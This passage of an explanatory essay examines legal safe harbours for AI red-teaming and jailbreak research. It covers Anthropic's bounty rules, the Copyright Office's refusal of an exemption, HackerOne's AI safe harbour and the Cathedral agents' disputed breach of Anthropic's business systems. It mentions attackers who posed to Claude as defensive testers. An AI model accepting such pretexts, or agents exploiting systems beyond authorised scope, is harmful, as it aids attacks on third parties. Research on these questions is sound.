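Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

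The usual score for a software flaw measures what an attacker could read, alter or shut down by exploiting it. Anthropic's draft scale instead measures how much the model's answer would help someone attack other people's computers, not whether the user reached a closed part of Anthropic's own. In the same post, Anthropic lists access controls as a layer of protection separate from classifiers and safety training. Its engineers evidently distinguish jailbreaking from getting round a login, although its usage policy puts both in the same clause.

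### Whether the finder is protected

Classification also affects the finder's legal position. Anthropic's security bounty policy includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and report vulnerabilities within its rules. Because jailbreaks are outside the bounty's scope, someone who e-mails one to Anthropic cannot be sure that the promise covers them. Anthropic also does not promise to leave their account open.

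Other protections have the same gap. Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, prosecutors should decline to charge good-faith research into security flaws, but a study of whether a chatbot gives racist answers may not count as security research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for AI safety researchers. They argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it.

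In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and 21 co-authors asked the large AI developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed established rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect researchers from losing their accounts. Since a company might favour friendly researchers, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, and that researchers should be able to appeal against a suspension. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support.

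Some evidence suggests that the risk deters people. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator would reproduce frames from well-known films. He opened a new account to continue, and Midjourney banned him again. The academics in *Sandvig* thought the legal risk serious enough to sue before they had tested any employment websites. In a survey that a US Commerce Department agency published in 2016, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw.

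This evidence is suggestive but limited. The survey covered ordinary software and what people might do, and nobody seems to have counted the AI studies that researchers abandoned or never started. The known lawsuits over prompts have been against competitors and sellers of stolen access, not academics. Researchers are more likely to lose an account than to be sued, and that can end a study halfway through.

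### The Copyright Office's refusal

Researchers also sought legal protection through an exemption from copyright law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, can grant exemptions from section 1201, the ban on circumventing copyright protections. Security research already had an exemption, and in the round that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for another for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in favour of protecting this kind of work.

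The Register recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. The Register accepted that the research was important, but found little evidence that section 1201 was hindering it. The difficulties researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own online services. An exemption from section 1201 cannot require a company to keep a researcher's account open or prevent the company from suing for breach of contract. The Register thought Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

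The refusal did not make jailbreak research illegal. Its reasoning may even help researchers slightly, because it separates account bans and terms of use from circumvention.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026 HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt. HackerOne (2026) says it gives researchers clear authorisation and legal protection when they test AI systems in good faith. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for security research. The new safe harbour extends to AI safety and other work on unintended behaviour and outputs, so it could cover someone who tests a model's refusals.

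Authorisation protects testers better than a promise not to sue, because access the owner has authorised in advance is not an offence under the CFAA. But a company can authorise testing only of its own systems, and the framework binds only companies that adopt it. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy is on HackerOne but uses Anthropic's own wording.

Companies and researchers may also disagree about what good faith means. In guidance on its safe harbour for security research, HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and tells researchers to ask first if their plans are borderline. If the two sides still disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. That works fairly well for software flaws, where researchers have had decades to develop shared habits, such as stopping once they have proved that a flaw exists. Jailbreak research has fewer settled habits, and a researcher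 may have to obtain many harmful answers to show that a jailbreak is universal.

### The case against broad protection

Anyone can claim to be a researcher. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they were doing defensive security testing, and they could have told Anthropic's staff the same. In a company's logs, an academic testing 50 versions of a request for malware may look the same as a criminal doing so. The academic will eventually report the results, but the company has to decide how to respond before then.

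Closing the account is the quickest way to stop someone who means harm. If security teams had to examine the motives of every self-described researcher before closing their account, attackers would have time to finish. A wrongly suspended researcher loses weeks of work, but leaving an attacker's account open may do much more damage to people outside the dispute.

A bug bounty payment can also conceal a crime. In 2016 two men downloaded data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, paid them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2025 and rejected his argument that the agreements had authorised the men's access after the fact.

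These objections are much stronger against protecting accounts from suspension than against a promise not to sue. A company that has promised not to sue good-faith researchers can still suspend an account immediately and restore it later. It can also judge good faith afterwards, by whether the person reported the flaw promptly, kept any data or asked for money. A broad legal promise with narrower protection for accounts would meet most of the concerns on both sides.

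Some companies prefer to vet testers in advance. Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing and bug bounty work because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell legitimate testers from attackers. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Anthropic is expanding its programme for vetted security professionals. Vetting keeps out most impostors, but it lets a company choose who examines its products. A non-disclosure agreement can also keep a researcher from warning the public about a weakness the company is slow to fix.

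### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with Cathedral, a start-up that had tested Anthropic's computers under its bounty programme. Former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to government agencies and companies. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reported that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

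The Washington Post, which reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, gives the fullest account. As 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) relays it, the agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and staff conversations on the workplace messaging service Slack about advanced models. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success.

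Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. The researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's AI code or its model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It also informed federal officials, and stopped using the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

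Cathedral called the intrusion a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software had been enough to endanger one of the most advanced of them. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the bounty's rules and had not disclosed everything it did during the intrusion. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the newspaper's invitation. He said the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

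The argument about the rules would depend on Anthropic's May 2026 policy, under which researchers must not exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it exists, must avoid reading or using the data behind it, and must not keep any. Reaching one salary record might be enough to prove that a path into the personnel system exists. Whether Cathedral needed to go on to the Slack conversations depends on details that neither company has published. Anthropic also judges good faith under its own safe harbour, and here it was judging a firm that had embarrassed it.

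The safe harbour matters a great deal for Cathedral because its agents obtained stored records from systems that were closed to outsiders. Without Anthropic's permission, the intrusion would have been unauthorised access on either reading of *Van Buren*. Permission to test Anthropic's systems would not necessarily extend to its software suppliers' computers. If Cathedral had instead spent those 12 hours persuading Claude to write a villain's speech, it would not have accessed any personnel files, and under Anthropic's policy its report would have gone to the e-mail address for jailbreaks.
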